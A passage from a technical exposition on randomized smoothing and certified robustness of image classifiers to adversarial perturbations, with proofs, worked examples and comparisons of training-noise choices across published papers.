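Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, gave the first such proof. Differential privacy is a property of randomized computations on a database: changing one record barely changes the probability of any output. Lecuyer and colleagues treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. If adding Gaussian noise ensures that the probability of any output changes by at most a factor e^β plus a small constant γ, then A keeps its lead whenever

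p_A > e^(2β) p_B + (1 + e^β)γ.

The factor e^β appears twice because the leader's share can shrink by that factor while the runner-up's grows by the same factor. The PixelDP system could also add the noise inside the network, and it averaged scores instead of counting votes.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, got a larger radius from the Rényi divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. The divergence of order α between Gaussians centred at x and x + δ is α‖δ‖²/(2σ²), and applying f to both can't increase it. Changing the winner of the vote requires a minimum divergence that depends on p_A and p_B, so a δ too short to produce that divergence can't change the winner.

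Cohen and colleagues then found the largest radius that the vote shares alone can justify:

**R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).**

With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A and Φ⁻¹(1 − p_A) = −Φ⁻¹(p_A), so R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In units of σ, the three bounds give these radii for two classes:

| Share of votes for A | Lecuyer and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
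| 99% | 0.55 | 1.91 | 2.33 |

### The base classifier that is easiest to flip

To prove the two-class formula, we fix a perturbation δ. The smoothed classifier still returns A at x + δ if f returns A on more than half of the noisy copies of x + δ. We know only that f returns A on a share p_A of the noisy copies of x, so we look for the worst case, which is the classifier with the smallest share of A at x + δ among all those with share p_A at x.

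At a point z, the ratio of the new density to the old one is

exp(δᵀ(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²)),

which rises in the direction of δ. The worst f must label enough points A to reach p_A under the old density, while collecting as little probability as possible under the new one. It should therefore use the points where the ratio is lowest. If some other f labelled a high-ratio point A and a low-ratio point B, then exchanging the two labels, in amounts that keep p_A fixed, would lower its share at x + δ. This is the argument of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which statisticians use to find the most powerful test between two hypotheses.

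The points with the lowest ratio form a half-space, so the worst f is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. It answers A when

δᵀ(z − x) ≤ σ‖δ‖Φ⁻¹(p_A).

Only the noise component along δ matters for this rule. Around x that component has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, which gives A the required share p_A. Around x + δ its mean is ‖δ‖, and the share becomes

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

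The lower bound on A's share exceeds 1/2 exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For example, if σ = 0.5 and A gets 90% of the votes, the certified radius is 0.64. A perturbation of length 0.5 can't reduce A's share below 61%.

With more than two classes, the same argument applies to each class other than the top one. In the worst case, Φ⁻¹ of the top class's share falls by ‖δ‖/σ and Φ⁻¹ of the runner-up's share rises by ‖δ‖/σ. The two values can't meet until ‖δ‖ reaches σ/2 times their initial gap, which is the certified radius.

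### What "tight" means, and what the theorem needs

The proof covers every possible f, so it needs no assumption about the architecture, the training or even whether f is deterministic. The bound is tight because, for any δ longer than R, some linear f has exactly the observed shares at x but makes g give another answer at x + δ. As *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out, two base classifiers with the same share at x get the same worst-case bound, however different they are elsewhere.

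A particular g can be far more robust than its certificate guarantees. In a one-dimensional example from Cohen and colleagues, σ = 1 and f returns B between −0.613 and 0.613 and A everywhere else. At x = 0, A gets 54% of the votes, so the certified radius is only 0.1. But B gets its largest share of the votes at x = 0 and still loses there, so g returns A everywhere and no perturbation changes its answer. Knowing more about f can close part of this gap. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) derives a larger radius from a bound on how fast the base network's output changes.

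The theorem requires counting every noisy copy. Some systems discard copies on which f is unsure and report each class's share of the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows how this can fail. In one example, σ = 1, and f returns class 0 for negative numbers and class 1 for positive ones. The system keeps only copies below −1 or above 1, where f is more than 90% confident. At x = −0.1, class 0 gets 57.6% of the remaining votes, for which the formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the answer changes at 0, only 0.1 away. The formula fails because the share of copies that the system keeps also changes as x moves. Out of all copies, class 0 gets 18.4% and class 1 gets 13.6%, which give the correct radius of 0.1.

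### The same theorem as a limit on slope

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proves the result in a different form. Let h be any function with values between 0 and 1, and let H(x) = E[h(x + σZ)] be its average over the noise. Then Φ⁻¹(H(x)) is 1/σ-Lipschitz, so it changes by at most ‖δ‖/σ when x moves by δ.

The proof bounds the slope of H. Along a unit vector u, it is

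uᵀ∇H(x) = E[h(x + σZ) uᵀZ]/σ.

For a fixed average H(x) = p, the derivative of H in the direction u is largest when h is 1 at the highest values of uᵀZ and 0 elsewhere, which is again the half-space. This maximum is φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the standard Gaussian density in one dimension. The derivative of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so by the chain rule the derivative of Φ⁻¹(H(x)) in the direction u is at most 1/σ for every p.

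If h is 1 where f returns A and 0 elsewhere, then H(x) is A's share of the votes. Applying the limit to the shares of A and B gives the radius R. Without Φ⁻¹ the guarantee is much weaker. The slope of H itself can reach φ(0)/σ, about 0.4/σ, and with only that limit a unanimous vote would certify a radius of just 1.25σ. (Salman and colleagues use a constant twice as large for this comparison and get 0.63σ.)

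The slope form also helps when the noise level should depend on the input. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that proofs based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma don't allow σ(x) to vary flexibly, and uses the Lipschitz proof instead. One smoothed model sets the noise level and certifies a radius within which that level stays constant. A second model classifies with that noise level and certifies its own radius. The final guarantee is the smaller of the two radii.

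### Estimating the vote by sampling

For a neural network, nobody can compute p_A exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They first run f on 100 noisy copies of x and take the most common class as their guess for A. Then they draw 100,000 fresh copies and count how often f returns that class. The copies have to be fresh because the class may have come first in the first sample partly by chance, in which case its share of that sample would overestimate p_A.

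From the second count they compute a lower confidence bound on p_A, which is below the true value with probability at least 1 − α, where α = 0.001. If the bound exceeds 1/2, the procedure returns the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise it abstains. So for each input there is at most a 0.1% chance that the procedure returns a radius within which g's answer can change.

The number of samples limits the radius, even when all n votes agree. A class with true share p gets n votes out of n with probability pⁿ, so the data can't rule out shares slightly below 1 at this confidence level. The lower bound is α^(1/n), and the largest radius is σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)):

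| Noisy copies, all voting for A | Largest certified radius, in units of σ |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 3.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35 |

Cohen and colleagues say that certifying a radius of 4σ with 99.9% confidence takes about 100,000 samples. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate, as their formula gives about 218,000 for exactly 4σ.

Sampling reduces the certified radius less when the votes are split. If 99% of the copies vote for A, the exact radius is 2.33σ. With the same split, a sample of 100,000 certifies a radius of 2.29σ, and a sample of 100 certifies only 1.35σ. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) derives approximate formulas for this reduction to help users choose a sample size.

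Certification takes a lot of computation because each input needs its own set of noisy samples. *RRISE* (2026) gives a figure of more than 1,500 GPU-hours for certifying the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set with 100,000 samples each. Predicting a class without a radius takes far fewer samples. Cohen and colleagues could often predict from 100, abstaining when the top two class counts were too close.

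An adversary can also try to make the classifier abstain. A perturbation slightly shorter than R can leave A only just ahead, so a small sample isn't enough to identify the most likely class. One remedy is to certify that A's share stays above some τ larger than 1/2. The worst-case share derived above then gives the radius σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(τ)), and *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) defines certified radii with such a threshold. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, requiring a 60% share reduces the radius from 0.64 to 0.51.

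The procedure also simplifies the several-class formula by replacing p_B with its largest possible value, 1 − p_A. The simplified formula certifies nothing when p_A is below 1/2, even if A is far ahead of every other class. With 45% for A and at most 10% for any other class, the full formula gives a radius of 0.58σ. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) compares the two formulas on a sample of ImageNet images. At σ = 0.25 the radii were the same, but at σ = 0.6 the simplified radius was zero and the full one was positive. The full formula needs a confidence bound for every class, so the allowed risk α has to be divided among them, which loosens each bound. The 2025 paper on the theoretical gap reduces this loosening by grouping the rarer classes together.

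### Linear base classifiers: voting changes nothing

Smoothing a two-class linear classifier f(x) = sign(wᵀx + b) gives back the same classifier, as the section on Gaussian classes explained. The certificate is exact too. Suppose x is at distance t = |wᵀx + b|/‖w‖ from the boundary. A noisy copy stays on the same side unless the noise component towards the boundary exceeds t, so p_A = Φ(t/σ). The certified radius is then

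σΦ⁻¹(Φ(t/σ)) = t.

The σ cancels because more noise gives a larger radius for the same vote share but also splits the vote by exactly enough to offset the gain. For a general f, the two effects don't balance. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes the usual tradeoff, in which too little noise gives a weak certificate and too much destroys the information about the class.

σ matters here only because the radius is estimated from samples. An input at distance 0.25 from the boundary has an exact radius of 0.25 at every noise level. But at σ = 0.05, that distance is 5σ, and 100,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of only 3.81σ = 0.19.

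So **voting adds no covariance term**. The σ²I in (Σ + σ²I)⁻¹m appears only if we fit f to noisy inputs.

### Certified accuracy in the worked example

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of inputs that g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. For Gaussian classes and a linear rule, we can calculate it exactly. Take equal priors, a boundary through the midpoint c of the class means, and weights w with wᵀm > 0. An input X with label 1 has the signed distance

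wᵀ(X − c)/‖w‖

from the boundary, which is positive on the correct side. The input counts towards certified accuracy when this distance is at least r. Since X has mean c + m/2 and covariance Σ, the signed distance is Gaussian with mean mᵀw/(2‖w‖) and standard deviation √(wᵀΣw)/‖w‖. The probability that it is at least r is therefore

**Φ((mᵀw/2 − r‖w‖) / √(wᵀΣw)).**

By symmetry, label 0 gives the same probability. At r = 0 the formula reduces to the ordinary accuracy on clean inputs.

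In the two-coordinate example, with Σ = diag(1, 0.01) and m = (2, 0.4), the clean rule has weights (2, 40), and its boundary is 0.25 from each class mean. The rule trained at σ = 0.5 has weights (1.6, 1.54), and its boundary is 0.86 from each class mean. When we smooth both rules with σ = 0.5 and query them at the mean of class 1, 69% of the clean rule's votes are correct, compared with 96% of the noise-trained rule's.

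| Radius r | Clean rule | Rule trained at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 88.2% |
| 0.1 | 91.0% | 85.3% |
| 0.25 | 49.9% | 80.0% |
| 0.5 | 1.25% | 69.0% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 42.3% |

The clean rule is better up to a radius of about 0.14, and the noise-trained rule is better beyond that. The clean rule gets its accuracy from the second coordinate, where the class means are only 0.4 apart. A short perturbation can cross that gap, and almost no input is 0.5 or more from the boundary.

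These figures assume exact vote shares, in which case the clean rule's 1.25% is the same at every level of voting noise. Estimating the shares from 100,000 noisy copies with σ = 0.5 lowers the noise-trained rule's 69.0% by about 0.4 percentage points, because an input then needs a true distance of about 0.507 to get a certified radius of 0.5. The certificate doesn't require the training noise to equal the voting noise, so a different training noise might give a better smoothed classifier.

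## The same discriminant as the best defence against a worst-case perturbation

In the two-coordinate example, the rule trained at σ = 0.5 has a higher certified accuracy than the clean-optimal rule at every radius beyond about 0.14, and at radius 0.277 no classifier does better. More generally, when two equally common Gaussian classes share a covariance, for every noise variance there is a perturbation length at which the noise-optimal discriminant has the smallest possible robust error.

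### The theorem

With the origin at the midpoint of the class means, the classes are N(μ, Σ) and N(−μ, Σ), where μ = m/2. An adversary who knows the label may add any perturbation of length at most ε. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved that a linear classifier is optimal against this adversary, and Dan and colleagues restated the result in a simpler form. Let z be the shift of length at most ε that minimizes (μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z), and let A² be the minimum. The optimal weights are w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z), and the smallest robust error is Φ(−A).

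No classifier can beat Φ(−A). A simple attack subtracts z from every input of class 1 and adds z to every input of class 0, which produces two Gaussian classes with means ±(μ − z) and covariance Σ. The Bayes error for these classes is Φ(−A), and the worst-case attack causes at least as much error as this one.

The linear rule reaches this bound. For a linear rule through the midpoint, the robust error is one minus the certified accuracy at radius ε, or

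Φ((ε‖w‖ − wᵀμ) / √(wᵀΣw)).

The best z has length ε and points along w, because otherwise turning it slightly towards w would bring the means closer together. So ε‖w‖ = wᵀz, and the numerator is −wᵀ(μ − z) = −A². The denominator is A, so the expression equals Φ(−A).

All this assumes ε < ‖μ‖. With a larger budget, the adversary can move both means to the midpoint, so every rule has a robust error of at least 50%.

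### Solving for the weights

Dan and colleagues leave z as the solution of a convex optimization problem, but for a Euclidean budget a Lagrange multiplier κ solves it. Setting the gradient of the objective plus κ(‖z‖² − ε²) to zero gives Σ⁻¹(μ − z) = κz. The left side is w, so z = λw with λ = 1/κ. Substituting this into Σw = μ − z gives Σw = μ − λw, and therefore

**w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹μ, where ε = λ‖(Σ + λI)⁻¹μ‖.**

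Kumano (2026) states the same solution in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*. The noise-optimal weights are (Σ + σ²I)⁻¹m with m = 2μ, so the noise-optimal and worst-case rules have the same boundary when λ = σ². As λ grows from 0 without limit, ε rises steadily from 0 toward ‖μ‖, so each budget ε below ‖μ‖ matches exactly one noise variance.

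In the example, μ = (1, 0.2) and Σ = diag(1, 0.01). At σ = 0.5, λ is 0.25 and w is (0.8, 0.77), which has length 1.11, so ε = 0.25 × 1.11 = 0.277. The adversary's shift is z = (0.2, 0.192). It moves the mean of class 1 to (0.8, 0.008), which gives A = 0.804 and a robust error of 21.1%.

| σ | Matching budget ε | Error on clean inputs | Error on noisy inputs | Robust error at ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
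| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.7% | 4.2% | 8.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 11.8% | 16.4% | 21.1% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 14.0% | 23.1% | 30.8% |

At ε = 0.277 the clean-optimal rule has a robust error of 59.8%, because its boundary is only 0.25 from each class mean. The nearest-class-mean rule has a robust error of 22.5%, which is almost as low as the optimum.

The two problems have the same optimal rule but different errors. With equal priors, the robust error at the matching budget is always higher than the Bayes error under noise. This is because A² is the sum of μᵢ²λᵢ/(λᵢ + λ)², where λᵢ are the eigenvalues of Σ, while the corresponding sum for noise has the larger terms μᵢ²/(λᵢ + λ).

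Kumano uses the formula to study linear transformers, which are simplified versions of the networks behind language models. After training against attacks on many Gaussian problems, a linear transformer with enough layers can approach the robust optimum on a new problem using only clean labelled examples from it. Kumano also proves that a network trained without attacks cannot do this, even with unlimited data.

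### Why smaller means can act like larger variances

Unlike noise, the adversary shrinks the means and leaves the variances unchanged. Along the i-th eigenvector, it shrinks the mean μᵢ by zᵢ = μᵢλ/(λᵢ + λ), which is a fraction λ/(λᵢ + λ) of the mean. In the example, this is 20% of the first coordinate and 96% of the second. Dividing the remaining mean, μᵢλᵢ/(λᵢ + λ), by the variance λᵢ gives μᵢ/(λᵢ + λ), the same weight that noise produces.

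The two problems share a discriminant because the surfaces of equal density for isotropic noise and the limit on the perturbation are both spheres. For any covariance matrix K, the same calculation with the budget zᵀK⁻¹z ≤ ε² gives w = (Σ + λK)⁻¹μ, the optimal weights under noise of covariance λK. If K = Σ, the weights get shorter as the budget grows but keep their direction. Bhagoji and colleagues single out this case, in which one classifier is optimal for all budgets and robustness does not reduce accuracy.

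### Unequal priors

*The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban, 2021) extends the theorem to unequal priors. The weights stay the same and the intercept is ½ log(π/(1 − π)). Halving the noise-optimal log-odds, 2wᵀx + log(π/(1 − π)), gives this robust rule, so both boundaries shift equally towards the rarer class.

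Dobriban and colleagues derived the case Σ = I differently, using the fact that half-spaces expand least under Gaussian measure. Their optimal rule multiplies the clean weights by 1 − ε/‖μ‖ and keeps the intercept. Noise multiplies the clean weights by 1/(1 + σ²), which is the same factor because the budget formula gives ε = ‖μ‖σ²/(1 + σ²) when Σ = I.

In one of the paper's illustrations, ‖μ‖ = 1, ε = 0.5 and 20% of cases are in class 1. The matching noise variance is 1. The best threshold moves from 0.69 to 1.39, beyond the mean of class 1. This change lowers the robust error from 20.8% to 18.6% but raises the clean error from 11.2% to 13.7%.

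An appendix of the same paper also links noise to the budget, but by matching signal-to-noise ratios, which gives 1 − ε/‖μ‖ = 1/√(1 + σ²). In the illustration, the noise variance is then 3. At that level the Bayes error under noise is indeed 18.6%, but the noise-optimal threshold is 2.77, which gives a robust error of 19.8%, hardly better than always answering 0. The appendix's claim that this noise level yields the optimal robust classifier is right only when the classes are equally common.

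Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues found that the larger boundary shift can increase the clean error of the robust-optimal rule when the classes become slightly unbalanced, even though the Bayes error is highest when they are equally common. With Σ = I, ‖μ‖ = 1 and a budget of 0.7, the rule's clean error rises from 15.9% for equal classes to 17.7% for a 40/60 split, where the Bayes error is 15.4%.

### A limit on each coordinate gives a sparse rule

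Many studies of adversarial examples limit the largest change to any single coordinate, called the l∞ norm, instead of the Euclidean length. For images, this means that no pixel may change by more than ε. The theorem of Bhagoji and colleagues covers this adversary too, but the solution is no longer ridge-like. If Σ is diagonal and the entries of μ are positive, the adversary reduces each entry by ε, or to zero if it is smaller than ε, so

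wᵢ = max(μᵢ − ε, 0)/Σᵢᵢ.

The adversary can cancel any coordinate mean smaller than ε, so the best rule ignores that coordinate. Input noise never removes a coordinate, because the weight μᵢ/(Σᵢᵢ + σ²) is positive at every noise level. In the two-coordinate example, an l∞ budget of 0.2 gives the weights (0.8, 0) and a robust error of 21.2%. The noise-optimal rule for σ = 0.5 keeps some weight on the second coordinate, but its robust error is only 21.3%.

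The difference can be larger when there are many weak coordinates. Dan and colleagues simulated 50 coordinates with Σ = I, a budget of 0.1 per coordinate and μ = (r + 0.1, 0.1, …, 0.1). The optimal robust rule uses only the first coordinate, and for r = 1 its robust error is 15.9%. The rule with weights μ, which is noise-optimal at every σ because Σ = I, has a robust error of 19.9%. As the sample grew, the robust error of a classifier that used the estimated mean as its weights levelled off above the optimum, whereas the error of one that first subtracted the estimated worst shift kept falling.

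The same paper gives a starker example with Σ = I in d dimensions, where the adversary can change each coordinate by up to 6/√d. In the first problem every entry of μ is 6/√d, and in the second μ = (6, 0, …, 0). Both have ‖μ‖ = 6 and a clean error of Φ(−6), about one in a billion. (The paper rounds this to 10⁻⁸, which is ten times too high.) In the first problem the adversary can cancel μ entirely, so the best robust error is 50%. In the second, the best robust error is Φ(−(6 − 6/√d)), which is still about one in a billion when d is 10,000.

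These problems have equal Bayes errors under isotropic noise at every σ, because the error depends on μ only through ‖μ‖ when Σ = I. For the same reason, they have the same worst-case error under any given Euclidean perturbation budget. The perturbation that ruins classification in the first problem is tiny in each coordinate but has a Euclidean length of 6.

Two problems with the same clean error can also differ in their robustness to Euclidean perturbations if their covariances differ. The two-coordinate example and a problem with Σ = I and ‖μ‖ = 2.24 both have a clean error of 1.3%, but at ε = 0.277 their smallest robust errors are 21.1% and 2.5%, respectively.

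### More classes and other distributions

With three Gaussian classes, shifting the means no longer reproduces the worst attack. Dobriban and colleagues take equally common classes centred at −1, 0 and 1, with variance 1 and ε = 0.3. The best classifier that gives the middle class an interval has a robust error of about 56%, but no allowed shift of the three means produces a Bayes error above 49%. An adversary attacking the middle class pushes some inputs left and others right, whereas shifting the mean moves them all in the same direction.

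The best rules under noise and under attack can also differ. When the middle class is rare enough, increasing noise gradually narrows its interval until it vanishes. Under attack, an interval narrower than 2ε is useless because the adversary can push every input out of it, so the best interval rule jumps from a wide interval to none.

For arbitrary distributions, Bhagoji and colleagues show that the smallest robust error depends on which inputs of opposite classes lie within 2ε of each other. The adversary can move two such inputs to the same point, so any classifier gets at most one of them right. With equally common classes, the smallest robust error is half the largest share of the two classes that can be paired off this way. They computed this minimum for pairs of image classes with 2,000 images each and compared it with the errors of networks trained against attacks. The networks' errors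 were higher, and the gap grew with ε, most of all on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

Noise depends on distances and frequencies in a different way, so without Gaussian classes the match can fail at every noise level. Suppose the clean input takes only four values:

| Input | Label | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.495 |
| 102 | 1 | 0.005 |

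With ε = 0.6, the adversary can move both 0 and 1 to 0.5, so the best classifier leaves 1 unprotected and protects the other three inputs, for a robust error of 20%. To protect those three, the first boundary must be at 0.6 or higher, and the boundary between 100 and 102 must be between 100.6 and 101.4. The noise-optimal boundaries are at 0.5 + 0.41σ² and 101 + 2.30σ². The first condition requires σ ≥ 0.50 and the second requires σ ≤ 0.42, so no noise level gives an optimal defence.

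## Whether training on noisy inputs gives the best smoothed classifier

The smoothed classifier g is useful only if the votes of the base classifier f go to the right class. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained f on inputs with the same level of noise they used for voting, and this is now common practice. Let α be the standard deviation of the training noise and β that of the voting noise.

### The argument for noise training

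The smoothed classifier g is right at x if f returns the correct label on more than half of the noisy copies of x. The noise-optimal classifier for level β is right on the largest possible share of noisy inputs, so it should give the most votes for the correct label. We should therefore train f with α = β.

A simple bound supports this. Let e be the share of noisy copies of an input on which f misses the correct label. If g is wrong on that input, some other class got at least as many votes as the correct one, so e is at least 1/2 and 2e is at least 1. If g is right, 2e is at least 0. Averaging over all inputs shows that **g's error is at most twice f's error on noisy inputs**. Noise training makes this bound as small as possible.

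The same reasoning applies to certified accuracy with two classes. An input misses a certified radius r only if e is above Φ(−r/β), so the share of such inputs is at most f's noisy error divided by Φ(−r/β). This bound weakens quickly as r grows. In the two-coordinate example with α = β = 0.5, the noisy error is 16.4%, so the bound on g's clean error is 32.8%, while the true value is 11.8%. At radius 0.5, the bound is 103%, which is uninformative, and the true share is 31%.

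Cohen and colleagues justify noise training in terms of likelihood. They want to maximize the log-probability that f classifies a noisy copy of an input correctly, summed over the training set. If we replace f's vote on each copy with the network's predicted probability q of the correct class, the desired loss for each input is −log E[q], where E averages over the noise. Noise training with cross-entropy instead minimizes E[−log q], which is an upper bound on the desired loss by Jensen's inequality, because −log is convex. The gap can be wide. If q is 0.9 on half of the copies and 0.1 on the other half, the desired loss is 0.69 and the noise-training loss is 1.20.

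### A better average can lose the vote

Both bounds allow a different f to give a better g. Suppose f is wrong on 30% of noisy inputs. If it is wrong on 30% of the noisy copies of every input, g makes no mistakes. But if it is wrong on just over half the noisy copies of some inputs and on none of the copies of the others, g is wrong on almost 60% of inputs.

Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, use a distribution on three points to show that noise training can favour one class heavily. Suppose half of all cases are at 0 with label 1, 45% are at −1 with label 0, and the remaining 5% are at 20, also with label 0. The labels are equally common and the clean input determines them. Let α = β = 2.5 and compare the noise-optimal f with one that copies the label of the nearest point:

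| Base classifier f | Answers 1 between | Error of f on noisy inputs | Error of g on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest point | −0.5 and 10 | 40.0% | 0% |
| Noise-optimal | −1.16 and 10.7 | 39.7% | 45% |

Near −1, the noise-optimal rule outputs 1 because slightly more cases start at 0 than at −1. This raises the average share of correct votes by about a quarter of a percentage point but lowers the share at −1 from 58% to 47%, so g misclassifies every case there. The left boundary is at −0.5 − 0.105α², which is below −1 once α exceeds about 2.2.

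(Mohapatra and colleagues also restate the likelihood argument of Cohen and colleagues, but with the inequality reversed: they call the noise-training loss a lower bound on the loss of g.)

### The best training noise for two Gaussian classes

With two Gaussian classes that share a covariance, f is linear and voting changes nothing, so g has the best clean accuracy when α = 0. Certified accuracy at a positive radius is another matter, because each radius below half the distance between the means has its own best noise variance, as the last section showed. For the two-coordinate example, the best α at each radius is:

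| Radius r | Best α | Certified accuracy with that α | Certified accuracy with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 98.7% | 88.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 92.1% | 85.3% |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 80.1% | 80.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 70.6% | 69.0% |
| 0.75 | 1.62 | 60.9% | 56.0% |

At radius 0.5 the best training variance is about 0.85, and the resulting rule has a clean accuracy of 86.1%. Neither number depends on the voting noise β, which only has to be large enough for the sampling procedure to certify the radius. With 100,000 copies, β = 0.5 can certify radii up to about 1.9. Setting α = β is therefore optimal only at the one radius where the best α happens to equal β, which is 0.277 for β = 0.5.

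The CIFAR-10 experiments of Cohen and colleagues don't show whether this carries over to networks, because the training and smoothing noise levels always changed together. At level 0.25, their smoothed network classified 77% of test images correctly and certified 42% at radius 0.5. At level 1.00, it classified 47% correctly and certified 34% at radius 0.5, but it also certified 22% at radius 1, where the level-0.25 network certified none. Cohen and colleagues suspected that training f to maximize certified accuracy at a chosen radius might do better than noise training.

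### Pal and Sulam: when voting moves the boundary

When the boundary is curved or broken, voting can change the classifier's predictions, and training noise may reduce the resulting error or increase it. Pal and Sulam study this for two classes, measuring the excess error (g's clean error minus that of the clean Bayes classifier) as a function of α and β. In their theory, whether training noise helps depends on the interference distance, which is the distance between separate regions where the Bayes classifier outputs 1. They use the smallest such distance for one result and the largest for another.

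Their theorems assume that training on noisy inputs produces the noise-averaged predictor, which is the appendix mistake described earlier. Whether a theorem still holds depends on the input density p.

Theorem 4.1 covers regions that are balls spaced far apart. The label is 1 with a fixed probability above 1/2 inside the regions and never outside, and both kinds of noise are uniform on a ball. If the gaps between regions are wider than either noise radius, g is worse with any training noise than with none. Averaging shrinks each region, because less than half of a noise ball centred on a curved boundary lies inside the region, and voting then shrinks it again. Theorem G.1 extends the result to allow a small error in learning the averaged predictor.

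This argument is correct if the inputs are uniform and the balls are well away from the edges of the domain, because the averaged and noise-optimal predictors then agree. It fails if inputs are sufficiently more common inside the balls than outside. The noise-optimal regions are then slightly larger than the true ones and voting shrinks them back, so some training noise helps even though the balls are far apart.

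Theorem 4.2 gives an upper bound on the excess error for any bounded domain. The bound is one minus the share of inputs that lie inside a region and further from its boundary than a distance that grows with both α and β. The bound therefore rises with α, but this doesn't show that the error rises. Pal and Sulam nevertheless take it as a sign that training noise can only hurt unless one assumes more about the data. The bound is also uninformative for images, because with β = 0.25 and 3,072 coordinates, voting alone adds nearly 14, the median length of the noise, to the required distance.

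The opposite case, Theorem 4.3, starts from a one-dimensional example. Inputs are uniform between −0.25 and 0.25, and the label is 1 except in a gap of width 0.04 in the middle. The voting noise is uniform on an interval of width 0.93. Without training noise, f outputs 1 on a total length of 0.46, and Pal and Sulam set it to 0 outside the data range. Label 1 gets at most 0.46/0.93 = 49.5% of the votes, so g outputs 0 everywhere and is wrong on 92% of inputs. With training noise of width 0.1, f also outputs 1 in the gap, so g outputs 1 everywhere between −0.25 and 0.25 and the error drops to 8%.

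The conclusion also holds with the correct noise-optimal predictor, but the example depends on how f labels points where there are no data. If the clean-trained f predicted 1 outside the interval, label 1 would get 96% of the votes and g would reach 8% without training noise.

Pal and Sulam then widen the gap to more than half the width of the training noise and conclude that noise training no longer helps. That step does rest on the wrong formula. With a gap of 0.06, the averaged predictor leaves the gap open and g is still wrong on 88% of inputs. The noise-optimal predictor also leaves it open, but it answers 1 up to 0.05 beyond each end of the interval, because every noisy input there came from label 1. These extra stretches win the vote for label 1 almost everywhere, and the error is 16%. (This assumes that f answers 0 where no noisy input can fall.)

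Pal and Sulam also simulated discs of radius 10, placed at random in a 100 × 100 square with a minimum gap between them. With a minimum gap of 3, training with noise (α > 0) never did better than training without it (α = 0). With smaller gaps, some α > 0 did better once β was large enough. These simulations also use the averaged predictor, which is correct except near the edges if the inputs are spread evenly over the square.

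Pal and Sulam trained real networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so these results don't depend on any formula. They trained a network at each of many values of α between 0 and 1, smoothed each one at various β in the same range, and measured clean error. They used 100 noisy copies of each MNIST test image and 200 copies of each of 4,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Some training noise was always better than none, and the best α generally differed from β.

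They take this as evidence that real images have a small interference distance. An equally good explanation is that a network that has never seen noisy images may classify them poorly, whatever the shape of the true regions. The experiments show that α = β is a poor default for clean accuracy, but they don't measure certified accuracy. It therefore remains open whether the best α rises with the target radius, as it does for Gaussian classes.

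### Shrinking regions and uneven classes

Mohapatra and colleagues study the other half of the procedure, the voting. They prove that a decision region contained in a ball of radius R disappears when β exceeds R√(c/d), where c is the number of classes and d the dimension. With two classes, a ball of radius 1 vanishes at β = 0.651 in three dimensions and at 0.141 in fifty. A region that stretches to infinity inside a cone doesn't vanish, but its tip recedes in proportion to β. With two classes, the tip recedes for every cone narrower than a half-space, while a half-space does not move, as in the Gaussian example.

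Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 all lie in a ball of radius √d/2. Mohapatra and colleagues conclude that a class whose region stays inside this ball has no certifiable points once β reaches 0.708. (If the region is the full ball, the certifiable points already vanish near β = 0.5.) Real networks evidently don't confine their regions to the ball, since the CIFAR-10 network that Cohen and colleagues smoothed with β = 1.00 still certified 14% of images at radius 1.5. Training on noisy images favors networks whose regions extend to where those images lie.

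The effect on individual classes is large all the same. Mohapatra and colleagues trained and smoothed CIFAR-10 networks at the same level and measured the accuracy for each class:

| α = β | Worst class | Best class | Mean certified radius, errors counted as 0 | Mean certified radius, correct images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
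| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 0.32 | 1.80 |

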